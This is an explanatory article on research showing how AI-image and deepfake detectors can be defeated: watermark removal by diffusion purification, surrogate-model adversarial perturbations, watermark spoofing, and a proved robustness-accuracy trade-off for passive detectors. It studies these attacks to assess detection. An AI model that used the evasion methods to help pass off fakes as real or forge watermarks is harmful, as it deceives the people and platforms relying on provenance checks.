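# Mehrdad Saberi's work on the weaknesses of classifiers that detect AI-generated images and deepfakes

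## What trained detectors do and what the 2023 paper tested

AI-image detectors estimate whether a picture is real or was made by a generative model. Interest in them grew with systems such as Stable Diffusion and DALL-E, which turn a sentence into a realistic picture. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2024) note in *AI-generated Image Detection* that people have already used such pictures to spread false stories about Joe Biden and Donald Trump. There are two kinds of detector. A passive detector is a classifier trained on real and fake images, and it needs no cooperation from whoever made the image. A watermark detector checks for a hidden signal that the generator embedded in the image.

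Mehrdad Saberi, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has worked on the weaknesses of both watermark detectors and passive detectors. In *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2024) attacked watermark detectors in several ways and proved a limit on what passive detectors can achieve. The two kinds are easy to confuse, so it helps to know how each works first.

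### From training images to a verdict

Developers train passive detectors by ordinary supervised learning. They collect and label real and AI-generated images, then fit a model that turns each image into numerical features and those features into a score, usually between 0 and 1, with a high score meaning "probably fake". The useful features are artifacts, small regularities that the generation process leaves in the pixels, mostly invisible to people.

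Detectors use different features. UnivCLIP, one of the detectors that Guo and colleagues benchmarked, passes the image through CLIP, a large pretrained vision network, and trains only one layer on top. FreqDetect converts the image to greyscale, splits it into spatial frequencies and applies logistic regression to them. DE-FAKE also uses a caption, on the assumption that a generated picture matches its prompt more closely than a photograph matches its description. Companies such as Hive and Illuminarty sell passive detection as a service.

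A classifier will learn any feature that separates the real training images from the fake ones, even if it has nothing to do with AI. If the fakes were mostly fantasy art and the real images mostly holiday photographs, a classifier could score well by recognising the subject matter. Guo and colleagues reduced this risk by using the captions of real photographs as prompts for the fakes, so that the real and fake images showed similar subjects. For each of their four datasets, they trained on 20,000 images and tested on 2,000 others.

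The detector flags an image as fake if its score is above a chosen threshold, often 0.5. The true positive rate is the share of fakes that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of real images that it flags. On Guo and colleagues' Stable Diffusion images, UnivCLIP flagged 95% of the fakes and 7% of the real images, while FreqDetect flagged 74% of the fakes and 15% of the real images.

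Whether a 7% false positive rate is tolerable depends on how many real images the detector checks. Guo and colleagues cite an estimate that the social network X publishes about 3,000 images a second. If nearly all of them were genuine, a detector with that error rate would wrongly flag about 200 every second.

Moving the threshold lowers one error rate but raises the other, so researchers often prefer a measure that does not depend on it. They usually use AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random fake above a random real image. Perfect ranking gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score real images above fakes.

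Suppose a detector gives three fakes the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three real images 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The fake has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs of a fake and a real image (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector catches two of the three fakes and raises one false alarm. At 0.65, it still catches two, with no false alarms. At 0.35, it catches all three, with one false alarm.

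If every score is halved, the order of the images stays the same, so the AUROC is still 0.89. But no fake scores above 0.5 any more, so a detector with that threshold catches nothing. This happens in practice. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) tested the detector DMID on *REALIS*, a dataset of 1.43 million real and generated images. For images from one generator, DMID reached an AUROC of about 0.92 but caught only 35% of them at the default threshold of 0.5.

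AUROC is still the sensible choice for comparing detectors that score on different scales. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, used it to judge the entries of 20 teams because it does not require a threshold fixed in advance. Saberi's theorem also limits AUROC. But a good AUROC only shows that a workable threshold may exist. Someone still has to find that threshold, and it may shift when the images change.

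### Reading a planted signal

A watermark detector checks only for a known signal hidden in the image. In StegaStamp, one of the schemes that Saberi and colleagues attacked, one neural network writes a string of bits into the image by slightly changing its pixels, and a second network reads the string back. If enough of the bits match the known string, the detector labels the image AI-generated. Tree-Ring, another scheme, hides a pattern in the random noise from which the generator starts.

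The threshold here is easier to justify than a passive detector's, because one can calculate how often a random string would match by chance. No comparable calculation exists for a classifier that has learned its own cues from examples. Guo and colleagues set their threshold so that the probability of a chance match was below 1 in 10,000.

The drawback is that someone has to add the watermark. *LAID* (2025), a study of lightweight detectors, calls the two approaches "active" and "passive", and counts watermarks, fingerprints and metadata as active methods. Active methods usually require changes to the image generator. They don't help when an image's origin is unknown and nobody marked it, or when the marking scheme is not public. Passive detectors exist largely for those cases.

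### Compression, noise and attack

Images rarely reach a detector untouched, and it matters a good deal what has happened to them on the way.

The most common change to an image is ordinary degradation, as when people crop or resize it or websites recompress it, without meaning to deceive anyone. This is already a serious problem for current passive detectors. In the REALIS tests, Gushchin and colleagues put each image through a random chain of one to five changes, mostly ordinary ones such as blur, compression and colour shifts, but also some adversarial attacks. On the hardest set of processed images, the best conventional off-the-shelf detector reached an AUROC of 0.550, barely better than guessing. The best detector they had trained on their own data reached 0.752. Much of the loss in performance came from false alarms on real images.

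Adding random noise is a simpler change of the same kind. The experimenter adds an independent random number to each pixel value, typically drawn from a bell curve whose width, σ, sets the strength of the noise. The noise does not depend on the detector, which makes it easier to analyze mathematically. Saberi's theorem on passive detectors deals with this kind of change, although in the theorem the noise is added to an internal representation of the image, not to its pixels.

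An adversarial perturbation depends on the detector, because the attacker computes a small change to the image to make the detector give a wrong answer. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines the result, an adversarial example, as an input that stays similar to the original but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker chose.

A rough calculation shows why a computed change is so much more powerful than random noise of the same size. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 values. If a detector's score were a weighted sum of these values, with weights of equal size, moving every value one step up or down at random would typically move the score by about 443 units, the square root of 196,608, because the effects mostly cancel. If the attacker chose each direction to lower the score, it would fall by all 196,608 units, over 400 times as much, with no pixel changing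 more than before. Real detectors are not weighted sums, but for small changes they often behave enough like one for the comparison to be useful. A detector can therefore withstand a lot of random noise and still fail against a tiny computed change.

Researchers limit such attacks with a perturbation budget, ε, which is the most that any pixel value may change. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so researchers write ε as a fraction of 255. With ε = 8/255, a value of 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128. Results at different budgets are hard to compare because a large enough budget lets the attacker replace the whole picture.

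What the attacker knew also matters when judging a reported attack. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target model and can calculate how each pixel affects its score. NIST notes that this is a very strong assumption, which researchers make mainly to test the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the model's parameters but can often submit images and observe either the scores or only the verdicts. According to NIST, recent query-based methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

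A black-box attacker can also train or obtain a surrogate model (called a "substitute" by NIST and in Saberi's paper) to stand in for the target. The attacker computes a perturbation with full access to the surrogate, then tries the altered image on the target. If the target also misclassifies it, the perturbation has transferred. Transfer is never guaranteed and depends on factors including the target's vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity.

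### What Saberi and colleagues attacked, and what they proved

Saberi has been a doctoral student at Maryland since spring 2023, advised by Soheil Feizi, and works mainly on generative models, watermarking and the detection of AI-generated content. *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* first appeared on 29 September 2023, with a revision on 14 February 2024. Saberi wrote it with Vinu Sankar Sadasivan, Keivan Rezaei, Aounon Kumar, Atoosa Chegini, Wenxiao Wang and Feizi. They presented it as a poster on 8 May 2024 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences.

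Most of the paper is about watermarks. It starts with diffusion purification, in which the attacker adds enough random noise to an image to hide a faint watermark, then cleans the image with a diffusion model, a generator that works by removing noise. Saberi and colleagues proved that if the watermark changed the image only slightly, no detector can then have low rates of both missing watermarked images and flagging unmarked ones. For watermarks that change the image more, such as StegaStamp and Tree-Ring, the proof no longer gives a useful limit and the attack works less well.

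Saberi and his coauthors used the surrogate attack against the heavier watermarks. They trained a small standard image classifier to tell watermarked from unmarked images, computed perturbations against it, and found that these also worked against the real watermark detectors. In a separate spoofing attack, they blended a watermarked noise image into a genuine photograph, which made watermark detectors flag the photograph as AI-generated. This could embarrass a developer if the photograph were obscene.

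The paper discusses passive detectors, which it calls "classifier-based deepfake detectors", only in its last part. The authors adapted their watermark proof to show that the more noise a classifier must withstand, the lower its maximum possible AUROC. They then checked this pattern using random noise on classifiers that detect manipulated faces.

| Attack or analysis | Kind of detector | Result |
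|---|---|---|
| Diffusion purification (add noise, then remove it) | Watermark, faint marks | Removes the mark with little change to the image |
| Surrogate attack ("model substitution") | Watermark, heavy marks | Defeats the detector without access to its parameters |
| Spoofing | Watermark | Real images pass as watermarked |
| Theorem | Passive | More tolerance of noise means a lower ceiling on AUROC |
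| Random-noise experiment | Passive, for faces | AUROC falls as tolerance of noise rises |

Saberi and colleagues report no surrogate attack on a passive detector. The closest they come is an illustration in an appendix, for which they computed small changes to face images that greatly shifted a classifier's internal representation. They had full access to that classifier, and they do not report whether its classifications changed. The paper therefore does not show how often an attacker can fool a passive detector.

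The mistake is easy to make because the title refers to "AI-Image Detectors" in general and to "Practical Attacks". The abstract introduces watermarking and classifier-based detectors together, describes the attacks, and mentions the trade-off for classifiers only in its second-to-last sentence. The surrogate in the watermark attack was also a trained image classifier, which adds to the confusion. A machine-written summary of *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists both kinds of detector, followed by vulnerabilities to "diffusion purification and model substitution". A reader who stopped there would reasonably assume that both attacks had worked on both kinds.

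In the abstract of *Building Trust in GenAI*, a PhD proposal presented on 4 September 2025, Saberi (2025) separates the work on watermarks from the work on detecting AI content. The purification proof and the evasion and spoofing attacks fall under provenance, the part that concerns watermarks. Under the detection of AI content, Saberi claims to "formalize a robustness–reliability trade-off", where reliability means catching fakes while raising few false alarms. The same sentence also mentions an attack that degrades a range of deployed detectors, but that attack works by paraphrasing, so it targets detectors of AI-written text.

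## The proved trade-off between robustness and accuracy

A passive detector can be very accurate by relying on details so fine that a little noise wipes them out, but it then loses that accuracy when someone recompresses the image. The theorem of Saberi and colleagues formalizes this known problem as an upper limit on AUROC, which depends on how close the fakes are to real images and how much noise the detector must withstand.

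The theorem uses two measures of how far apart real and fake images are, and an artificial example shows how they differ. Suppose the first pixel had an even value in every real image and an odd value in every fake, and the images were otherwise alike. A detector that read this pixel would never be wrong, but changing the pixel by one brightness step would change its output. The total variation (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. In this example TV is 1, the maximum, because an odd first pixel is certain for fakes and impossible for real images. The Wasserstein distance (W) is the least average distance that images from one distribution must be moved to match the other. In this example W is tiny, because moving one pixel by one step turns a fake into a real image. The proof relies on the fact that adding noise to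 distributions with a small W makes them overlap, which lowers their TV.

### The theorem

In *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, a detector D turns an image x into a latent representation φ(x), the list of numbers that a network's earlier layers produce, and then classifies that list. Random noise of size σ changes the list. D is (σ, α)-robust if it classifies the noisy list the same way as the clean one with probability at least 1 − α. This must hold for both real and fake images, whichever label D gives them. With α = 0.01, for example, at least 99% of the fakes that D detects must still be classified as fake after the noise. The probability is an average over images, so D may still be inconsistent on a few of them.

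The theorem also needs a function ψ that turns distance into distinguishability. Take two images whose representations lie a distance d apart, and surround each with a cloud of noise. ψ(d) is an upper limit on the TV between the two clouds. It must be concave, meaning that its graph never bends upwards. Theorem 2 then states that every (σ, α)-robust detector satisfies

AUROC(D) ≤ [ψ(W) − ψ(W)²/2] / (1 − α) + (1 + 2α − 2α²) / [2(1 − α)]

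where W is the Wasserstein distance between real and fake images, measured in the latent representation.

### The proof

The proof pairs each fake with a real image so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible. This minimum average is W by definition. Adding noise makes the partners' distributions overlap, and if the partners are a distance d apart, the TV between those distributions is at most ψ(d). The TV between all noisy fakes and all noisy real images can't exceed the average of ψ(d) over all pairs. Because ψ is concave, that average is at most ψ(W) by Jensen's inequality, so the TV between the two noisy distributions is also at most ψ(W).

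This limits the AUROC on noisy inputs. "The score is above the threshold" is an event like any other, so at any threshold the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by at most TV. The curve of one rate against the other therefore lies below a line that starts at height TV and rises at 45 degrees until it reaches 1. The line cuts a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV off the unit square, which leaves an area of 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, or 1/2 + TV − TV²/2. (The paper writes that the difference between the two rates equals TV. Only "at most" is true in general, but the proof needs nothing more.)

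The last step uses robustness to relate D's performance on noisy images to its performance on clean ones. If noise rarely changes D's output, it can make D miss at most a fraction α of the fakes it caught, and can add at most α to its false positive rate. From this, Saberi and colleagues derive that the clean AUROC is at most the noisy AUROC divided by 1 − α, plus α. A robust detector can't do much better on clean images than on noisy ones, because it can't make much use of any detail that the noise would erase. Combining this bound with the previous steps gives the theorem.

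### What the ceiling looks like in numbers

With Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, ψ(W) = erf(W/(2√2σ)), where erf is the error function, a standard function that rises from 0 towards 1. Only the ratio W/σ matters. For α = 0.01, the formula gives these values:

| W/σ | ψ(W) | Ceiling on noisy AUROC | Ceiling on clean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
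| 2 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 2.6 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

If a detector tolerates noise half as large as the gap between real and fake images, its AUROC can be at most 0.97. Doubling the tolerance lowers this limit to 0.83, and doubling it again lowers it to 0.69. When W/σ, the ratio of the gap to the noise, exceeds about 2.6, the formula gives a number above 1, which doesn't restrict AUROC because AUROC cannot exceed 1 anyway.

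The result is also sensitive to α, the fraction of verdicts allowed to flip under noise. At W/σ = 1, increasing α from 1% to 5% raises the ceiling from 0.83 to 0.90, and increasing it to 10% raises the ceiling to almost exactly 1. So the theorem mainly constrains detectors that hardly ever change their verdict under noise.

### How far the premises hold

The noise is random, and it acts on φ instead of on the pixels. A detector that withstood every change of a given size would also withstand random changes of that size, so the ceiling would apply to it too. But a detector that withstands random changes may still fail against computed ones, which are far more powerful.

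The noise is also larger than it appears from the ratio W/σ. This is an inference from the definitions, not a point that Saberi and colleagues make. σ is the size of the noise in each number of φ(x), whereas W measures distance across all the numbers together. If φ(x) contains 10,000 numbers, noise with σ = 1 typically moves it by about 100 (the square root of 10,000), almost entirely in directions unrelated to the difference between a fake and its real partner. At W/σ = 1, the noise therefore moves the representation about 100 times as far as the average gap between partners. This is a severe test, and there may be no image that would produce the noisy representation. It's unclear whether a detector ever needs to tolerate this much noise to handle ordinary compression.

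W depends on φ, which the designer of the detector chooses. Rescaling φ leaves the ratio W/σ unchanged because W and σ grow together, but using a different network or layer can change it. Suppose the early layers map real images to values near 0 and fakes to values near 100. With σ = 1, the ratio is about 100 and the ceiling vanishes. But φ itself may now be fragile, if a slight change to the pixels can move its output from 0 to 100.

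In an appendix demonstration in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, changes to face images that look small in print greatly shifted a classifier's internal representation, which suggests that this concern is real. The search for these changes had no cap on their size, and the paper does not report how large they were, so the demonstration is more an illustration than a measurement. It does show that tolerance of noise in φ guarantees little about tolerance of changes to the image itself. A fair comparison of two detectors would require measuring W and σ in a space that they share, such as the pixels.

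The proof also requires more than the definition provides, which the paper does not discuss. The definition concerns a detector that outputs "real" or "fake", and so has one threshold. AUROC covers every threshold, and the proof uses the robustness condition at each of them. A detector could, for example, give every clean fake a score of 0.4 and every clean real image 0.3, with scores that never reach 0.5 under any noise. At a threshold of 0.5 it always answers "real", so it is perfectly robust under the definition, and its AUROC is 1 even if W/σ is tiny. To rule this out, the theorem has to assume robustness at every threshold. This is a strong assumption, because at a threshold so high that only a handful of images pass, even mild noise will push some of them below it.

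The same inequalities also imply a weaker result, which the paper doesn't state, when only the threshold in use is considered. The true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most (ψ(W) + α)/(1 − α), which is about 0.40 at W/σ = 1 and α = 0.01. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of real images could then catch at most about 45% of fakes. This form of the trade-off is arguably more useful to anyone running a detector at a fixed threshold.

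### Do better generators bring fakes closer to real images?

Saberi and colleagues point out that the trade-off gets worse as real and fake images become more alike. The conclusion that detection must get harder with each new generator also requires the assumption that better generators reduce W.

The evidence on image quality casts doubt on that assumption. In *Are High-Quality AI-Generated Images More Difficult for Models to Detect?*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored the output of recent text-to-image generators with preference models, programs that predict which pictures people will like. Existing detectors tended to detect the higher-scoring images more easily. Short prompts produced images that scored higher and were easier to detect. They found that images with strong colour saturation, high contrast, rich texture and simple structure tended to score higher and be easier to detect.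 They were able to improve off-the-shelf detectors by using such traits to choose which patches of an image to feed them.

The relationship between image quality and difficulty of detection is less consistent when whole generators are compared. Gushchin and colleagues used preference models to compare seven generators on identical prompts. Kandinsky-5's images were the hardest to detect, with an AUROC of 0.61, but ranked only fourth for quality. Images from the top-ranked generator, HiDream-I1-Full, were fairly easy to detect, at 0.83. For video, *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) likewise reports that quality and difficulty of detection don't rise together.

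None of this contradicts Theorem 2. A preference score measures how much people like a picture, and they may well like pictures that are more saturated and dramatic than most photographs, and therefore further from the real distribution. These studies also tested existing detectors, not the best possible ones. More direct measurements of closeness to real images do show the expected pattern. *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (2025) uses FID, a form of Wasserstein distance between the statistics of real and generated images in a network's feature space. On simple datasets such as FashionMNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, the FID was low and the fakes were nearly indistinguishable from the real images. On more complex datasets, the FID was higher and trained classifiers did better. They also did better as resolution increased, because the generator struggled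 more with larger images. So the assumption is reasonable if "better" means statistically closer to photographs, but doubtful if it means more attractive.

### The experiment on manipulated faces

To check the theorem, Saberi and colleagues used FaceForensics++, a collection of 1,000 videos and copies of them in which software has manipulated the faces. They chose the FaceSwap manipulations, which rely on classical computer graphics, and the DeepFakes manipulations, which use a learned model. They took five random frames from each video, cropped and aligned the faces, and made sure that no person appeared in both the training and test images. The FaceSwap set had 4,316 original and 3,529 manipulated images for training, and 1,059 original and 1,857 manipulated images for testing. The DeepFakes set was almost the same size.

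They trained two standard networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-16-BN, to tell original faces from manipulated ones. In each network, they fixed the layers before the last two convolutional blocks as φ and treated the remaining layers as the detector D. They then trained a series of detectors on noisy representations, with σ between 0 and 20. Fixing φ was sensible because it keeps W the same while the tolerance to noise varies.

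Training with more noise produced detectors that tolerated more noise. To measure each detector's tolerance, Saberi and colleagues drew ten samples of noise per test image and found the noise level σ at which 1% of classifications changed. They ran five independent trials and plotted AUROC against this tolerance. AUROC fell as tolerance rose, for both networks and both kinds of manipulation.

The direction of the results matches the theorem, but the experiment is a weak test of it. Saberi and colleagues did not estimate W, so we can't tell how close the detectors came to the theoretical ceiling. A detector trained on heavy noise might also lose accuracy for ordinary reasons, such as the noise making useful features harder to learn, long before reaching the ceiling.

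An upper estimate of W seems to have been possible. Each manipulated video has an original, so one could match their frames and average the distance between the representations. W can't be larger than that average, and an overestimate of W still gives a valid, if looser, ceiling. The same paper uses this method for watermarks, measuring the distance between marked and unmarked copies.

The experiment is also narrow in scope. Both manipulations were already several years old in 2023, and both replace a face in existing footage, while a text-to-image model generates the whole picture. Because the noise was random, the experiment doesn't provide an attack success rate.

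### The earlier bound for text, and a reply to it

The formula in the middle of the proof had appeared six months earlier in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, where Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved that the AUROC of any detector is at most 1/2 + TV − TV²/2. Here TV is the total variation between human and AI text. Four of the five authors also worked on the image paper, and they thank Saberi for his insights. By this bound, if TV is below 0.2, even the best detector has an AUROC below 0.7. To catch 90% of AI text while wrongly flagging only 1% of human text, a detector needs a TV of at least 0.89.

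This bound needs no assumption about robustness, but it would be of little use for images like those with the odd and even pixels, where TV is 1 and the ceiling is therefore also 1. The image theorem has a lower ceiling because it also requires the detector to withstand noise.

The text bound, too, supports pessimism only if better models reduce the distance, and Sadasivan and colleagues offer some evidence that they do. They trained small networks on artificial three-token sequences, for which they could calculate TV exactly, and found that it fell as the networks grew. They also compared web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Because estimating TV over all possible texts is impractical, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups. The estimated TV fell with model size at every sequence length. But this sorting can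 only hide differences, so the true TV may be much larger than these estimates and may not have fallen in the same way.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the inequality but argue that it understates what detectors can do, because a detector often sees more than one sample from the same source. A suspected bot on social media, for example, has usually posted many times. If the samples are independent and the two distributions differ at all, the TV between sets of samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as the sets grow. With a TV of 0.1, one sample allows an AUROC of about 0.6 at best, but enough samples bring that limit arbitrarily close to 1. The number of samples needed grows as 1/TV², so if a generator halves the TV, the detector needs four times as many.

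In one of their experiments, giving a simple classifier two passages instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, combining two independent passages would raise 0.73 only to about 0.81, so something besides the extra evidence probably contributed. The general point doesn't depend on this figure, but it does require independent samples. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of text detection, cautions that a longer text may contain more evidence, but the basic formula does not guarantee that the error approaches zero.

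Neither group applies the reply to images, but it could be extended to Theorem 2. Suppose that a detector judges n independent images from one source together, with separate noise on each, and that every fake is about the same distance from its real partner. The distance between whole sets then grows as the square root of n, while σ stays the same. At W/σ = 0.5, where a single image allows an AUROC of at most 0.69, 16 images would raise the ratio to 2 and the ceiling to 0.97. With 27 images there would be no ceiling, so the theorem would no longer rule out a perfect detector, though it might still be impossible to build one. The calculation also assumes that the images are all real or all fake, so it doesn't cover an account that mixes real photographs with a few fakes.

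Even a short video gives a detector hundreds of frames to work with, but neighbouring frames are nearly copies of each other. Chakraborty and colleagues have a second formula for dependent samples, in which the number required also grows with the strength of the dependence, ρ, which runs from 0 to 1. If we apply this formula to the frames of a single video, with its unstated constant set to 1, each extra frame adds at least one to the number required once ρ is as large as the TV, so the requirement becomes impossible to meet. For a TV of 0.1, this would happen at a dependence of only 0.1.

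That is a rough extrapolation from a formula meant for text. Extra frames can still help if compression disturbs each one differently, because pooling them cancels part of the disturbance. Pooling adds little when the manipulation has left almost no trace in any frame. Saberi and colleagues classified their five frames per video separately, so their experiment doesn't show how much pooling would help.

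In their survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) compare the two text results and note that the amount of text available from one source depends on the application. The same is true of images. A platform investigating a network of fake accounts may have thousands of images to pool, but a newsroom checking one anonymous photograph has a single sample, so the reply doesn't help in that case.

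## Attacks on detectors, with and without access to the model

Theorem 2 and its experiment deal with random noise. Someone who wants a fake to pass as real can compute the change instead.

### Why a computed change does more than noise

In the earlier example of a detector that adds up weighted pixel values, random changes mostly cancelled while computed ones added up. Suppose such a detector receives a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values. Each value lies between 0 and 1, and each weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. If every value moves by 1/255, a single brightness step, an attacker who chooses the directions can lower the score by about 0.59 (150,528 × 0.001 × 1/255), while random directions typically move it by about 0.0015.

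Suppose a fake scores 0.1 above the threshold. The computed change lowers its score by 0.59, taking it far below the threshold. To flip the verdict, random changes of one step would have to move the score about 66 times as far as they usually do, which in practice never happens. Even random changes ten times as large would flip it less than once in a billion tries. To move the score by 0.59, the random changes would have to be about 388 steps each, and there are only 255 steps between black and white. This detector would therefore pass any realistic test with random noise but still fail against a computed change too small to see.

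Real detectors are more complicated, but they show the same kind of gap. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) compared computed changes with random noise within the same perturbation budgets in *RAID*, a benchmark for the robustness of passive detectors. Averaged over seven detectors, the noise lowered AUROC by 10% to 16% of its original value, depending on the budget. The computed changes lowered it by 65% to 87%, even though the attack had no access to the detector under test.

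### Early attacks on a passive detector

Carlini and Farid (2020) gave an early demonstration of attacks on passive detectors in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*. Their main target was one of the best classifiers of the time. Although trained on fakes from a single generator, ProGAN, it also recognised images from about ten others, with an AUROC of about 0.95. It also coped well with blurring and JPEG compression, so it was robust by the usual tests.

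With full access to the classifier, Carlini and Farid reduced its AUROC to 0.0005 using changes of at most 1/255 per value, the same size as in the example above. Nearly every altered fake then scored below nearly every real photograph. Changing 1% of the pixels by one step got half of the fakes past the classifier, while making half of the real images look fake required changing just under 7% of the pixels.

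The classifier was also unusually fragile. An ordinary object classifier with the same architecture needed changes ten to sixteen times as large before it failed. When Carlini and Farid averaged the perturbations over 2,000 images, they saw a regular pattern aligned with the 8-by-8 blocks of JPEG compression. They suspected, but did not confirm, that the training images contained a compression artifact, which would mean the classifier had partly learned a cue unrelated to AI generation.

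For the black-box attack, they trained their own classifier, a smaller network with a simpler training procedure. Its AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.96 for the target. The perturbations they computed against it still cut the target's AUROC to 0.22, so an attacker evidently doesn't need a surrogate as good as the target.

However, the figure of 0.22 comes from one pair of classifiers, both of them ResNets trained on ProGAN images. Later measurements show that such similarities make transfer more likely, so the result proves that a surrogate attack can work but is weak evidence of how often one does.

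Carlini and Farid also doubted that a real adversary would always bother with perturbations. Someone who needs a portrait for a fake profile can use any convincing face. If a detector catches 90% of fakes, an attacker who uploads one generated portrait after another will get one past it after ten attempts on average, without computing any perturbations.

### The surrogate attack on watermarks

For the watermark attack in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, Saberi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 as the surrogate, using 7,500 watermarked and 7,500 unmarked images. It learned to tell them apart with more than 99.8% accuracy. The attacker only has to collect enough watermarked images, for example from the internet, and never has to query the real watermark detector.

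Tree-Ring's AUROC fell to 0.14 at ε = 2/255. StegaStamp withstood larger changes, with an AUROC of 1.00 at 4/255 and 0.92 at 8/255. It fell to chance level (0.49) only at 12/255, where the changes may be visible. The attack also altered unmarked images to make them look watermarked, so the AUROC of 0.14 reflects both removed and forged watermarks and is not the share of watermarks erased.

The same logic applies to passive detectors. An attacker needs labelled examples of both classes to train a surrogate, and these are easier to get for passive detection than for a watermark, since anyone can download photographs and generate fakes. The surrogate and the target then perform the same task, so they may well rely on some of the same cues.

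But passive detectors may also rely on different cues from one another, so success against watermarks can't be assumed to hold here. Any network that learns to recognise a particular watermark has to pick up some trace of the same signal, and Saberi and colleagues noticed that their perturbations for a given watermark looked roughly alike from image to image. Passive detectors have no prescribed signal to find, so one may depend on fine pixel statistics and another on the broader features that CLIP extracts. A change that removes the first kind of evidence can leave the second intact, so how often perturbations transfer between passive detectors has to be measured directly.

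For detectors of AI-written text, Saberi co-authored a 2025 paper in which an attack guided by one detector transferred to others.

### How often one surrogate is enough

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) report the most systematic measurements for deepfake images in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* They trained 60 detectors by combining six network architectures, two kinds of pretraining (on everyday objects or on faces) and five selections of fakes. Using two attacks, they perturbed 2,000 manipulated face images against each detector, with ε = 8/255, and tested the results on all the others. This gave 3,540 pairs of surrogate and target detectors for each attack.

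The first attack, AutoAttack, is a standard combination of methods for testing robustness. The second, CW-EOT, looks for a change that still works when the image is slightly rotated, shifted or rescaled, so it depends less on the surrogate's exact response. With full access to the detector, both attacks succeeded on more than 99.7% of the fakes it had previously caught. With a single surrogate, the average success rate was 7.21% for AutoAttack and 19.52% for CW-EOT.

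Those averages look reassuring, but they mix well-matched surrogates with poorly matched ones. Mamede and colleagues compared pairs that were alike in all but one respect, to see how much each similarity added to the success rate:

| What surrogate and target share | AutoAttack, percentage points | CW-EOT, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | +22.3 | +13.5 |
| Kind of pretraining | +9.4 | +21.3 |
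| Selection of fakes for training | +3.2 | +19.0 |
| Broad family of architecture only | +3.7 | +7.1 |

Developers often start from a few publicly available pretrained networks, so an attacker without access to the detector can choose a surrogate deliberately and has a fair chance of guessing the right network. The average attack success rate across surrogates may also be low even when attacks made with one of them succeed very often.

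Mamede and colleagues also checked whether, for each fake, at least one perturbed version in the collection fooled the target. When every other detector could serve as a surrogate, this was true for 96.37% of the fakes. They then excluded surrogates that had the target's architecture or whose training data included all of the target's fakes. The figure was still 64.48%, and CW-EOT alone reached 62.59%. The remaining surrogates could still share the target's pretraining, so they were not completely dissimilar to it.

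The 64.48% is an upper bound for this pool of surrogates and these two attacks. It assumes that the attacker always picks the right version of each image, which requires knowing how the target responds. The study's design implies 60 to 80 versions of each fake to choose from, so even weak attacks could produce a high bound. If each of 60 versions had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 95% of the time. An attacker who can test images on a public website might come close to the bound. One who gets a single attempt, with no feedback, should expect a success rate nearer the averages, or better with a well-chosen surrogate. The bound doesn't cover other methods, such as computing one perturbation against several surrogates together.

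The detectors had a mean AUROC of 0.93 on fakes of the type they had trained on, but only 0.75 on a mixture of all types. The attack success rates exclude fakes that a detector missed even before the attack, so they understate how many would get through in total. It's also unclear whether stronger detectors would show the same pattern.

### Several surrogates at once

An attacker can avoid much of the matching problem by computing one perturbation against several detectors, because a change that fools all of them is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one. Eddoubi and colleagues tested this with seven detectors and images from four text-to-image models.

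At ε = 16/255, perturbations computed on one CLIP-based detector reduced the AUROC of the other CLIP-based detectors to 0.20 or less. They hardly affected two detectors built on convolutional networks, whose AUROC stayed at 0.93 or above. Eddoubi and colleagues also attacked six detectors together and tested the seventh, leaving out each detector in turn. The AUROC of the left-out detector fell to between 0.02 and 0.36, with 0.13 and 0.26 for the two convolutional detectors.

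The benchmark consists of images perturbed to fool all seven detectors. Its main part contains 24,000 images (19,200 fake and 4,800 real) at each of three perturbation budgets, and two further sets made with other attack algorithms bring the total to 216,000. Anyone can test a new detector on these images without carrying out an attack.

The attack weakened all five recent detectors that other groups had trained independently, but by different amounts. At 8/255, OmniAID's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.29 and DDA's from 0.93 to 0.52. The drops were smaller for AIDE (0.78 to 0.66), DDD (0.89 to 0.71) and Effort (0.70 to 0.56). The near-total failures among the original seven detectors therefore don't extend to all of the newer ones.

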